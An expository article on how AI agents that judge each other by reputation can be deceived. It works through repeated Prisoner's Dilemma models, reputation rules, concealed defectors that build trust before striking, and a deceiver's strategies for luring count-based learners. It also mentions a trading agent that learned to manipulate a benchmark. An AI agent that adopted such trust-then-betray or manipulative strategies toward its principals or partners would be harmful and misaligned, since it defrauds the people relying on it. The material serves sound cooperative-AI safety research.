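# Deception and betrayal among cooperative AI agents that judge each other by reputation

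## Cooperation, defection and reputation in repeated encounters

AI agents that buy, sell, negotiate or share work on their owners' behalf have to decide which other agents to rely on. An obvious guide is an agent's reputation, which is what others expect of it based on past conduct they have seen or heard about. Reputation gives agents a reason to behave well, since those with a bad record lose partners. But an agent that plans to cheat also has a reason to behave well for a while, so that others will trust it.

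Suppose a manufacturer gives an AI agent a budget to buy electronic components. The agent finds a supplier, also an AI agent, with a perfect record: every past customer reports that the goods arrived on time and matched the description. The buyer still starts small. It places twenty orders of $2,000, pays for each in advance, and receives what it ordered every time. Then the factory needs a large batch, and the buyer sends $100,000. Nothing arrives, and the supplier's account has closed. The buyer made no obvious mistake. It checked references and tested the supplier with small orders before trusting it with a large one, and all of that evidence was genuine.

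Researchers study problems like this under the heading of cooperative AI. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) describe the aim as helping humans and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They say this requires agents to understand one another, communicate, make commitments that hold, and have institutions such as norms and legal systems. Where interests partly conflict, each side has an incentive to deceive, and an agent that learns to send messages others take as honest has also learned something useful for lying. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) catalogue how groups of advanced agents can go wrong. The buyer's loss falls under what they call conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Two of their seven risk factors, private information and the difficulty of making credible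 commitments, bear on it directly. They expect AI agents to attract little trust by default, partly because an owner can deploy them remotely and easily create or destroy them.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of the buyer's problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate, which benefits both if both do it, or to defect, which benefits the defector and harms the other player. Neither can bind the other to a promise. The payoffs, with their usual textbook values, are the temptation (T = 5) for defecting against a cooperator, the reward (R = 3) for mutual cooperation, the punishment (P = 1) for mutual defection and the sucker's payoff (S = 0) for cooperating with a defector.

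| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is therefore the better choice either way, but two players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create the same dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation first tested the game in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists.

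In the components case, the buyer pays before the supplier decides whether to ship. Once the money has arrived, the supplier gets 5 by not shipping and 3 by shipping. A buyer that foresees this keeps its money, so both still end up with 1. David Hume described the same problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could use the other's help, but neither expects the favour to be returned, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

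The game is useful for reasoning about incentives but is a poor test of how a given AI system will behave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons for caution about experiments in which language models play it. The game probably appears in the models' training data, their choices change with the wording of the story, and they may detect that they are being tested.

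### What repetition changes

If players expect to meet again, defecting now can reduce a player's later payoffs. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much those later payoffs count. It can represent patience, so that a payoff one round away is worth δ times the same payoff now, or the probability that there will be another round. The mathematics is the same either way. Under the second interpretation, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so δ = 0.9 means ten encounters on average.

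Two strategies appear most often in the literature. A player using grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects, then defects forever. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies its partner's previous move.

Grim trigger makes the calculation simple. Against it, a player that always cooperates earns

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ) = 3/(1 − δ).

A player that defects at once collects the temptation and then mutual defection for the rest of time:

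T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ) = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

So the threat of permanent defection keeps a partner cooperating if the next round counts at least half as much as this one. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* applies the same payoffs to two construction firms bidding for city contracts. There, a firm that always undercuts a grim-trigger rival averages 4 per round when δ = 1/4 and 2 when δ = 3/4, compared with 3 if it cooperates.

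Tit-for-tat is a milder threat than grim trigger, because a defector can restore cooperation by accepting one bad round. A player that alternates defection and cooperation against it earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which with these payoffs beats steady cooperation unless δ is at least 2/3. When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, grim trigger therefore deters a partner that tit-for-tat would not. But tit-for-tat is forgiving, whereas a player using grim trigger can never return to mutual cooperation after a single defection, even an accidental one. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which programs played each other hundreds of times. Tit-for-tat won twice, the second time in a field of sixty-three whose entrants had all seen the first result. Axelrod credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating promptly, forgiving, and being easy to understand.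 Its success also depended on the other entries, since unconditional defection would have done best against opponents that ignore history.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. At any value of δ, always defecting is also the best reply to a partner who always defects. Cooperation also breaks down if both players know which round is the last. Suppose both sides know there will be exactly twenty orders. Both defect on the twentieth because they have no future trade to lose. On the nineteenth, both know that they will defect on the twentieth whatever happens now, so they have no reason to cooperate and defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier order, back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people mostly do not play this way. In long games of fixed length, they behave much as they do in open-ended games, except in the last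 few rounds. This can be rational when players are unsure what kind of partner they face. For the components buyer, an ending that only one side knows about is a worse danger. A supplier that has already decided to close its account next week has a δ of zero, while the buyer still expects years of trade.

Even a supplier with no plans to leave might have cheated, because the threshold of one half assumes that every round is worth the same. Suppose one order is k times the normal size, with payoffs to match, and ordinary orders follow it. Cheating on the big order gains the supplier k(T − R), or 2k, but loses it R − P in every later round, for a total of δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.98, that loss is 98 points. Cheating on a normal $2,000 order would gain only 2 points, but the $100,000 order is fifty times larger, so cheating on it gains 100. Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as a valuable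 asset that an agent can put up as collateral, and here that collateral was worth slightly less than the supplier's gain from cheating.

### Reputation among strangers

The buyer drew on two kinds of evidence. The twenty small orders were its own experience, and an agent that rewards or punishes partners for how they treated it practises direct reciprocity. The other customers' reports were second-hand, and acting on how partners treated others is indirect reciprocity. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that direct reciprocity relies on individual memories, while indirect reciprocity relies on a group's collective memory. Indirect reciprocity can work even if no two agents ever meet twice. It also increases what a cheater stands to lose. If nine other buyers of the same size would leave on hearing of the fraud, the supplier stands to lose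 980 points of future trade, so a gain of 100 is no longer enough to make cheating worthwhile.

To judge each other by reputation, agents need a rule that turns conduct into reputation. The simplest is image scoring, under which an agent's score goes up when it cooperates and down when it defects. But this rule also penalizes honest agents for refusing to help cheats. Suppose scores start at zero, each act moves them by one point, and agents help anyone whose score is not negative. Agent A meets a known cheat with a score of −3 and refuses to help, so A's score drops to −1. Agent B sees only the −1 and refuses to help A, so B's score drops too. A could have protected its score by helping the cheat, but if every agent did that, cheats would fare as well as anyone else and scores would no longer matter. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* calls this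 the rule's Achilles heel.

The economist Robert Sugden's alternative, standing, takes account of whom an agent refused. Everyone starts in good standing. An agent loses it by failing to help a partner in good standing, but keeps it after refusing a partner in bad standing. Agent A can therefore turn the cheat away, and B will still help A. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* cites an analysis by Ohtsuki and Iwasa, who compared several such rules and found that standing strategies beat scoring strategies in most cases. However, standing requires more information. To judge a refusal, an observer has to know the refused agent's standing at the time, whereas an image score is a single running total.

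Neither rule makes learning agents cooperate by itself. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) reviews an experiment in which agents learned by trial and error and shared a central reputation scheme. Theory predicted that the scheme would support cooperation, but the agents settled into poor outcomes. When Anastassacos and colleagues let learning agents choose their partners by reputation, the agents came to prefer partners with a cooperative history, and cooperation spread. But each agent's public reputation consisted only of its most recent action. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that an agent could occasionally cooperate to attract a good partner and then exploit it, which the experiments did not explore. Longer memories and better scores do not remove that possibility, and defectors can also attack the scores themselves.

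### Open and concealed defectors

An open defector defects from the start without hiding it. It does limited damage. A partner using grim trigger loses one point, only once, because it scores 0 instead of the 1 it would have scored from mutual defection. If later partners hear about the defection, they lose nothing. A concealed defector cooperates to win trust and intends to defect when it would gain the most from doing so. Its strike is its first defection against a partner that trusts it.

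The difference between the two is deception, which Hammond and colleagues define as "taking actions designed to mislead others". Somewhat more exactly, one agent deceives another when it causes the other to hold a false belief in order to gain from it. An agent can do this without words. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which a trading agent, trained to maximise profit, learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading other traders about market conditions. The components supplier need not have lied either, since every delivery was real and the buyer's false belief was only about the next one. Deception also depends on intention, so a supplier that meant to ship the big order but went bankrupt first has let the buyer down without deceiving it, though the buyer's records would look the same in both cases.

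This puts any agent that judges by reputation in a bind. If it never trusts, it gives up the gains from cooperation, and if it trusts on evidence, a concealed defector can feed it the evidence. The size of the problem shows up in the buyer's total payoff over the twenty small orders and the large one, counting the large one fifty times and leaving out discounting:

| Buyer's policy | Honest supplier | Concealed defector |
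|---|---|---|
| Never pays in advance | 70 | 70 |
| Pays in advance for small orders only | 110 | 110 |
| Pays in advance for everything | 210 | 60 |

A buyer that trusts fully does best by far with an honest supplier but worst with a concealed defector, finishing behind an agent that never trusted anyone. Paying only for small orders is safe but forgoes 100 points whenever the supplier is honest. On the large order, paying earns 150 points if the supplier ships and 0 if it does not, while keeping the money earns a certain 50. The buyer should therefore pay if it thinks the chance of delivery is above one in three. After twenty perfect deliveries and a page of good references, most estimates would be much higher. But the supplier chose to make those deliveries and profited from them too, earning 3 points for each instead of the 1 it would get without a trade.

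## Why a good record does not reveal intentions

How far twenty perfect deliveries should raise the buyer's estimate depends on what a dishonest supplier would have done with the same orders. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let p be the initial probability that a partner is committed, meaning that it cooperates in every round whatever the temptation. Let L be the probability that an uncommitted partner would have produced the same perfect record. A committed partner always produces one, so the revised probability is

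p / (p + (1 − p)L).

Suppose half of all partners are committed to cooperating and the rest defect at random in one round out of ten. An uncommitted partner gets through 20 rounds without defecting with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so a perfect record over those rounds raises the probability that a partner is committed from 0.50 to about 0.89. Now suppose the rest are concealed defectors that have not yet defected. They are certain to have the same record as committed partners, so the likelihood ratio L is 1 and the probability stays at 0.50, as it would after 200 rounds without a defection.

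Most real populations probably contain some of each. If 40% of partners defect at random and 10% are concealed defectors, the figures change as follows:

| Kind of partner | Before any rounds | After 20 cooperative rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | 0.500 | 0.771 |
| Defects at random, one round in ten | 0.400 | 0.075 |
| Concealed defector | 0.100 | 0.154 |

The buyer is right to be more confident than it was at the start. But the probability that it faces a concealed defector has risen by half, because the record has mostly ruled out the clumsy cheats. Committed partners still outnumber concealed defectors five to one, as they did before the first order.

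Records also tend to leave out the circumstances in which a partner acted. In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2024) study a player who wants to deter attacks and whose challengers know how often it has fought but not what provoked it. A player that has fought half the time may fight only when attacked or may fight at random, and only the first policy deters attacks. They find that the record deters challengers if fighting is relatively more attractive to the player when it has detected an attack, because challengers can then infer that a rational player with this record must be fighting in response to attacks. If fighting is relatively more attractive when there was no attack, the record deters almost no one, unless challengers already thought it fairly likely that the player was committed to responding only to attacks.

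The same reasoning applies when a buyer's references give a supplier's delivery rate but not the size of the orders. A supplier that fails to deliver 5% of its orders gains most if those are its largest ones, so the buyer should suspect that the undelivered orders were the largest.

### Why selfish players imitate cooperators

In a game with a known last round, two selfish players defect from the start if each is certain that the other is selfish. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows how much this changes if one player has a small doubt. In the components case, the buyer believes that with probability q the supplier can only play tit-for-tat, and that otherwise the supplier is selfish and can play any strategy.

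Kreps and colleagues set the payoff for mutual defection to 0 and for mutual cooperation to 1. On that scale the textbook payoffs become 2 for the temptation and −0.5 for the sucker's payoff. With n rounds left, the argument runs like this:

1. If the supplier ever gives away that it is selfish, the usual backward reasoning applies. Both sides defect from then on and earn 0.
2. The buyer can cooperate until the supplier first defects, and defect after that. Against a tit-for-tat supplier this earns 1 in every round, and against a selfish one it loses at most 0.5. The buyer can therefore expect at least qn − 0.5. If it defected in the previous round, it has to absorb one retaliation first, and the figure is q(n − 1) − 1.
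3. A selfish supplier can play tit-for-tat itself. It then never ends up more than 2.5 points behind the buyer, which guarantees it at least q(n − 1) − 3.5.
4. If the supplier defects now, it gets at most 2 and then nothing. If it cooperates, it gets at worst −0.5 now and at least q(n − 2) − 3.5 from the remaining rounds. Cooperating is better whenever n is greater than 2 + 6/q.

With q = 0.1 the threshold is 62 rounds, so in a hundred-round game a selfish supplier will behave exactly like a tit-for-tat player for at least the first 38 rounds. The buyer learns nothing from watching the supplier during those rounds, so its estimate stays at 0.1. A rational buyer in this model cooperates because it knows that even a selfish supplier has reasons to behave well for now, not because the good record has fooled it.

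Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose, so cooperation can last much longer than 38 rounds. The number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game, so longer games are more cooperative overall. Kreps and colleagues do not work out when the supplier defects, because play near the end is very complex.

The two agents can cooperate even when the buyer knows the supplier is selfish, as long as the supplier is not sure that the buyer knows. The supplier still plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving the buyer, and the buyer pretends to be deceived because it does better that way than under open hostility. Cooperation can therefore last a long time without either agent believing in the other's goodwill.

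The result depends on what the players suspect. In a second version, the suspicion is that a player enjoys mutual cooperation, rather than that one plays tit-for-tat. If only one player is under suspicion, both defect throughout. If both are, cooperation and constant defection are both possible. Andreoni and Miller tested the tit-for-tat version in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it predicted people's behaviour well.

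### Enemies that act as friends

A selfish supplier would willingly keep trading if the incentives were right. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers an agent that must decide whether to trust another that may want it to fail. The other agent can show that it is reliable only by acting reliably. In the main model, an adviser repeatedly informs a decision maker about matters whose importance varies at random. The adviser may be a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants to mislead the decision maker. An enemy has to be believed first, so it may give accurate advice for a while and later use the reputation it has built to deceive.

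For example, suppose an enemy gains as much from a successful lie as the matter is worth, and loses the same amount by telling the truth. Today's matter is worth 1 and tomorrow's is worth 10. If the enemy lies today, it gains 1 and nobody listens to it again. If it tells the truth today and lies tomorrow, it loses 1 and then gains 10, which comes to 8 with a discount factor of δ = 0.9. The decision maker benefits from the good advice today, but that advice leads it to trust a much more harmful lie tomorrow. For the same reason, a seller may be honest in a string of small sales and then cheat on a large one.

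Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how to manage and exploit a source of secret intelligence, note that in the wider literature trust-building typically comes before exploitation.

Honest agents may also distort their records. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models a decision maker consulting an adviser who may be biased towards one option. Recommending that option lowers the adviser's reputation even if the recommendation turns out to be right, because biased advisers recommend it more often. An honest adviser who wants to be heard in future may therefore recommend the other option even when its evidence favours the first. If it cares enough about future influence, its advice conveys no information. Judging agents harshly for anything a defector might also do can thus make honest agents less informative without exposing the defectors.

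### When a strike pays

The components supplier struck because its gain from one unusually large order exceeded the value of the trade it would lose. In general, if a buyer using grim trigger places an order of stake s and every later order has stake 1, a strike pays when

s(T − R) > (R − P)δ/(1 − δ).

With the textbook payoffs, T − R and R − P are both 2 and cancel out. The agent then gains by striking if s is greater than δ/(1 − δ), which is also the expected number of later rounds. At δ = 0.9, the current order has to be more than 9 times the normal size.

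A buyer that responds to a good record by placing a much larger order can therefore create the incentive to cheat that the record seemed to rule out. The incentive depends on the size of the order compared with the trade that will follow it. If the buyer had moved permanently to $100,000 orders, the supplier would have had far more to lose, and any supplier with δ of at least one half would have gone on delivering. A single large order followed by a return to small ones is much riskier. If the factory can wait, the buyer can avoid the problem by splitting the batch into fifty orders of $2,000 and paying for each only after the previous one has arrived.

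This assumes that the buyer knows δ, but it usually doesn't, because a supplier that is about to close can have the same record as one that isn't. A concealed defector that sees a large order coming can also wait for it while profiting from the buyer's small orders.

### Starting small

A buyer who eventually wants to place larger orders would naturally start with small ones and increase them gradually. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* analyses this approach for two partners who are unsure of each other's motives and jointly set the stakes over time. In the most efficient equilibria, they generally start small and let the stakes grow, and good and bad types separate quickly. Good partners can reach cooperation however pessimistic they were at first. Intuitively, a small enough first stake is worth risking even when betrayal is probable.

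How fast orders grow determines which defectors reveal themselves early. Suppose each order is g times the size of the last. Compared with not trading, a supplier earns 2 per unit of stake by delivering and 4 by defecting. Delivering now and defecting on the next order earns 2 + 4δg per unit of the current stake, where δ is the supplier's discount factor. Waiting is therefore better than defecting now if δg is greater than one half.

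If orders stay the same size, a supplier with δ below one half defects on the first order, when the buyer has little to lose. If orders double each time, only suppliers with δ below one quarter defect on the first order, and the others wait for a larger order. Increasing order sizes quickly therefore screens out fewer defectors.

Increasing orders gradually is expensive for honest partners. If the buyer starts at $2,000 and doubles each order, it reaches $100,000 after six orders. By then it has given up trade worth about five full-size orders, compared with ordering $100,000 every time. If it increases each order by 10% instead, it needs 42 orders and gives up trade worth about 31 full-size ones. An honest supplier shares this cost and cannot prove that the caution is unnecessary.

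Some defectors are easier to discourage. A fraudster with no real business might only break even on honest deliveries, perhaps because it buys the components at full price. It gains nothing from the small trades, so it waits only if the next order is enough larger to make up for the delay, which requires g > 1/δ. With δ = 0.9, it cheats immediately if orders grow by less than 11% each time. With δ = 0.98, the buyer has to keep increases to about 2% to get the same result, and needs 194 orders to go from $2,000 to $100,000. Honest suppliers therefore have to wait longer for large orders when the fraudster is more patient.

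No schedule of rising orders will expose a patient supplier that profits from honest trade. If the supplier expects to stay in business, it is harmless, since it will keep delivering out of self-interest. But if it secretly plans to leave, it can deliver every order at a profit until the last, then cheat on that one. Gradual increases still limit the damage if it has to leave early. If orders grow by 10% each time, the thirtieth is worth about $32,000, whereas orders that double would have reached the full $100,000 long before then.

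The partners also have to stick to the schedule. After a few good rounds, a buyer will be tempted to skip ahead, and a defector that expects this has a reason to wait before defecting. Watson found that the quick separation of types contrasts with what happens under a strong requirement that agreements survive renegotiation. In an experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson, people who played a Prisoner's Dilemma twice were more likely to cooperate in the first round when the second had much higher stakes. They may have been signalling goodwill, but higher stakes in the second round also give a concealed defector more reason to cooperate in the first.

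### Whether more honest partners help

Li and Lukyanov (2025), in the Toulouse School of Economics working paper *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework*, find that having more honest agents in a population does not necessarily make it safer for everyone. In their overlapping-generations (OLG) model, each player meets two different partners, one when young and one when old. Honest players cooperate with anyone who has not betrayed a cooperator. Selfish players always defect when old, because their reputation can no longer affect them. A young selfish player can exploit an honest partner immediately and carry a public stigma, or cooperate. Selfish players in this model cooperate only to keep their record clean for a betrayal in old age.

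The results depend on b, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, when mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection yields 0. If b is below 2, more honest players always mean more cooperation. With b = 1.5, no young selfish player cooperates when fewer than a third of the population are honest, and all of them do when more than half are. If b is above 2, the same population can settle into different outcomes when the share of honest players falls within a certain range. With b = 3, that range is between half and two-thirds. Young selfish players may then all cooperate, all defect, or do some of each, depending on what they expect from others. The textbook payoffs correspond to b = 2, the boundary between the two cases.

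Li and Lukyanov argue that an increase in honest players can come with a shift to an outcome with less cooperation, but nothing in their model makes the increase cause the shift. In the mixed outcome, more honest players do directly reduce cooperation. According to their formula with b = 3, the proportion of young selfish players who cooperate drops from 66% to 38% as the honest share rises from 55% to 60%. But that outcome is fragile, because a few extra cooperators would make cooperation worthwhile for others, and the population would move towards everyone cooperating. The model is a good reason not to rely on honest partners to keep selfish players cooperating when betrayal is very profitable, but it isn't a reason to want fewer honest partners.

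The same paper finds that clearing old records at random never increases cooperation. Clearing them may let defectors escape punishment, and it does nothing for cooperators, who have no stigma to clear. However, in this model, only players who actually betray someone acquire a stigma. *Cycles of Distrust* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2012) studies groups that can mistake a good action for a bad one and know little about how a conflict began. In that line of work, as Li and Lukyanov describe it, conflicts eventually end because people come to suspect that the conflict began with a misunderstanding. Whether clearing records helps therefore depends a good deal on how often the records are wrong.

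Agents could also judge each other by whether they keep their word. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a firm that announces the quality it will provide before each sale. Its costs vary, and high quality is worth providing only when they are low. If costs are low 80% of the time, a firm that must provide high quality every time to keep its customers' trust may average a profit of only 0.6 per sale, because it sometimes delivers at a loss. A firm that customers trust to announce its plans truthfully can average 0.8.

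If customers think that promises of high quality come mainly from cheats, honest firms stop making them and everyone earns nothing. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a little uncertainty about what the firm can do prevents this. For example, a contractor might occasionally be too ill to do good work, or an inspection might rule out bad work. Honest firms then make every kind of announcement at least some of the time, so customers can't treat any announcement as proof of dishonesty. If there is a 1% chance that only high quality is possible and a 1% chance that only low quality is, a sufficiently patient firm is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 0.778.

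That guarantee also covers opportunistic firms, which can copy the honest ones and earn the same trust. A record of kept promises is more flexible than a record of particular actions, but as evidence of intentions it has the same weakness.

### Reputations that fade

In most of the cases so far, partners could see exactly what an agent did. Often, though, they see only a rough indication, such as a late parcel that might be the supplier's fault or the courier's. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that under these conditions, if an agent is only imitating a committed type and would gain in any single round by acting differently, its partners will eventually learn what it is.

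Small lapses do little damage to a good reputation. Suppose a committed supplier's parcels are late 5% of the time and an ordinary supplier's are late 15% of the time. If a buyer is 50% sure that the supplier is committed, one late parcel reduces this to 25%. If the buyer is 99% sure, it falls only to 97%. A trusted supplier can therefore cut corners occasionally and lose almost no trust. But the lapses add up, and over a long enough period the buyer will see too many late parcels to blame on the courier.

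The supplier cannot avoid this by never cutting corners. If its partners expected it never to cut them, they would learn nothing from a late parcel and would not react to one, so the supplier would have no reason to take care. This problem disappears when partners see every action perfectly, because a single deviation exposes the supplier and brings punishment. Better monitoring can therefore let a false reputation last forever, although it does so by making the supplier behave well.

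The result offers limited protection against a strike. It describes the very long run and sets no deadline, so a reputation can be highly profitable for a long time before it fades. It also assumes that agents never change type. Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of lasting reputation need some way to renew uncertainty about who the agent is, such as letting its type change over time. An AI agent can change type when its owner replaces the model behind an account but keeps the account's name and record.

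Partners may also tolerate lapses they can see. *Trust and betrayals* (Pei, 2021) models sellers who all gain from betraying buyers and differ only in how much it costs them to provide good service. Buyers see all past outcomes and trust a seller as long as the chance of good service is high enough. In equilibria that give sellers nearly their best possible payoffs, a high-cost seller can build up a reputation, exploit it, and then rebuild it.

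A seller can gain substantially when buyers don't know its costs. Suppose buyers need at least a 50% chance of good service, a betrayal earns the seller 1, and good service costs the seller either 0.2 or 0.6. If buyers knew which kind of seller they faced, a patient high-cost seller could average at most 0.4 per period. When they don't know, it can average about 0.62 by passing for a low-cost seller some of the time. The low-cost seller gets at most 0.8 either way.

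## How an agent that predicts from past behaviour is lured and exploited

The buyers in those models consider why a supplier behaves well. Many learning agents instead assume that a partner will keep behaving as it has. A poker program counts how often its opponent raises, and a purchasing agent counts how many orders arrived. Counting works well if the other side's behaviour stays the same. But the other side chooses the moves that the learner counts, so it can behave one way until the learner has adapted and then change its behaviour to exploit it. Researchers call this the get-taught-and-exploited problem, a name that goes back to Sandholm's *Perspectives on multiagent learning* (2007).

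An agent can be lured this way only because it adapts. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has an equilibrium strategy that guarantees a certain average payoff, the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose each move at random with probability one third, and the value is 0. Nobody can lure a player who sticks to it, but that player only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock. To profit, the player has to switch to paper, and then loses if the opponent switches to scissors.

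In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) built a poker program that predicts how an opponent will act from how their past play differs from equilibrium. It then plays the best reply to that prediction. The program won more against several opponents than a near-equilibrium strategy did, but Ganzfried and Sandholm warn that an opponent could trick such a program for several rounds and then exploit it in turn.

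The game of matching pennies illustrates the trade-off. One player wins a point if two coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. A player that ignores a forecast of its opponent's coin and chooses at random averages 0 when it could have won 1, a shortfall of 1. A player that always follows the forecast has no shortfall when the forecast is right, but when the forecast is wrong it loses 1 instead of winning 1, a shortfall of 2. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) shows that the worst shortfall with a correct forecast and the worst with a wrong one add up to 2, so the player can reduce one only by increasing the other. A forecast based on the opponent's past moves is especially risky, because the opponent can decide when the forecast will be wrong.

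### Count-based learners and the deception bonus

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) works out how much a deceiver can gain in this way, and compares the deceiver to a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money. The paper studies count-based learners, which choose their actions using only how many times the other player has made each move. Its main example is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks whichever action would have earned the most in total against all the moves so far. ERM is the best possible rule if the other player draws every move at random from a fixed distribution.

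Counts also ignore the order of moves. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent that keeps cycling through rock, paper, scissors in that order. A learner that only counts moves will record each one a third of the time and classify the opponent as random, even though every move is predictable.

Ahmadi and colleagues measure what deception adds by comparing it with what the same player could earn without it. Their benchmark is the payoff from the best fixed mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each move and which the player could announce in advance and then follow while the learner makes its best reply. Economists call this payoff the Stackelberg value. Randomising does not count as deception here, since the learner can know the probabilities and still not know the next move. The deception bonus is the extra total payoff that the best sequence of moves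 earns over the benchmark.

In one of their games, the learner tries to match the deceiver's move and the deceiver tries to avoid a match. The learner can also sit out by playing c, which earns it a tiny positive payoff. In each cell, the deceiver's payoff comes first.

| | Learner plays a | Learner plays b | Learner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deceiver plays a** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, tiny |
| **Deceiver plays b** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, tiny |

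If the deceiver announces that it will play one move noticeably more often than the other, the learner matches that move and the deceiver loses. The deceiver's best announced strategy is therefore to play each move half the time. The learner then sits out, and the deceiver earns 0.

Now suppose it announces nothing and plays b, a, b, a and so on against an ERM learner. The learner keeps a running total of what each of its actions would have earned, and breaks ties by choosing the first action in the table.

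| Round | Running totals for a, b and c | Learner plays | Deceiver plays | Deceiver earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | a | b | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1, tiny | b | a | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, tiny | c | b | 0 |
| 4 | −1, 1, tiny | b | a | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, tiny | c | b | 0 |

Rounds 4 and 5 then repeat for the rest of the game. Over 100 rounds the deceiver earns 51 points, whereas the announced strategy would have earned it nothing. The learner's counts are accurate throughout, since the deceiver plays each move half the time, as it would have under the announced strategy. The learner loses because the order of the moves makes b look best exactly when the deceiver is about to play a.

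A small change to the game can make the bonus arbitrarily large. The deceiver gets a third move, c, which takes an enormous sum B from the learner if the learner also plays c, and otherwise earns nothing. As before, the deceiver plays b, then a, and the learner responds by playing c in round 3. The deceiver also plays c in that round and collects B. It could not have done this openly, because the learner would not have sat out by playing c if it had thought there was more than a tiny chance of the deceiver playing c. This strike resembles the components supplier's, but it comes after only two ordinary rounds.

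In other games there is no bonus. If one of the learner's actions is best whatever the other player does, the learner always chooses it and nobody can lure it away. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an ERM learner defects from the second round at the latest, so it is safe from betrayal but never gets the benefits of cooperation.

Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus in random games, with 500 trials for each setting. It was substantial in zero-sum games and grew with the number of actions. In general-sum games, where both players can gain or lose together, it was consistently low. They suggest that deception tends to help the deceiver in competitive settings but offers little advantage where players can collaborate.

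A learner can do badly even when the bonus is low. In the example of the buyer deciding whether to pay in advance, the payoffs are again 3 each for a delivery, 5 to the supplier and 0 to the buyer for a theft, and 1 each for no trade. An ERM buyer that has received 20 deliveries has a running total of 60 for paying and 20 for keeping its money. Each failed delivery adds 1 to the total for keeping it. The supplier can therefore take the money 40 times in a row before the totals are level. Over the 60 orders, the supplier averages 4.33 and the buyer averages 1, which is what the buyer would have earned by never trading.

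Yet the deception bonus in this example is zero, because the supplier could do just as well by being open. If it announced that it would ship one order in three, paying would still be just worthwhile for the buyer, and the supplier would again average 4.33. The benchmark assumes the supplier can openly commit to cheating on most orders and still keep its customer. Few real suppliers could, so the bonus can understate how much they gain from deception.

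### Whether deception is hard to compute

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best deception against an ERM learner is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists expect no algorithm to do it efficiently in every game. Even guaranteeing some fixed fraction of the best total is NP-hard, including in zero-sum games. In one game that illustrates the difficulty, the learner makes the move the deceiver is waiting for only when the running totals of all its other moves cancel out. With payoffs based on the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, this takes the deceiver 12,901 rounds.

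The hardness result gives a learner little protection, because a deceiver needs only a profitable deception, not the best one. Alternating between two moves was enough in the game above. The hard cases also involve many possible moves. When the deceiver has few, it can compute the best sequence by building up from short histories to long ones, because the learner's next action depends only on how often the deceiver has made each move. With two moves and 100 rounds, there are only about 5,000 possible pairs of counts. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether finding the best sequence is still hard in zero-sum games whose payoffs are whole numbers that stay small compared with the number of rounds.

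A learner that forgets old moves to keep up with a changing partner is easier to exploit, because the deceiver can repeat the same trick. Suppose the learner remembers only the last m moves. The deceiver can spend m rounds filling that memory with whatever history suits it, use the next m to profit from the learner's response, and start again. Ahmadi and colleagues' version of this strategy earns at least half the best possible total, provided the deceiver's payoffs are never negative. For a fixed number of moves, the time needed to compute the strategy grows only polynomially with m.

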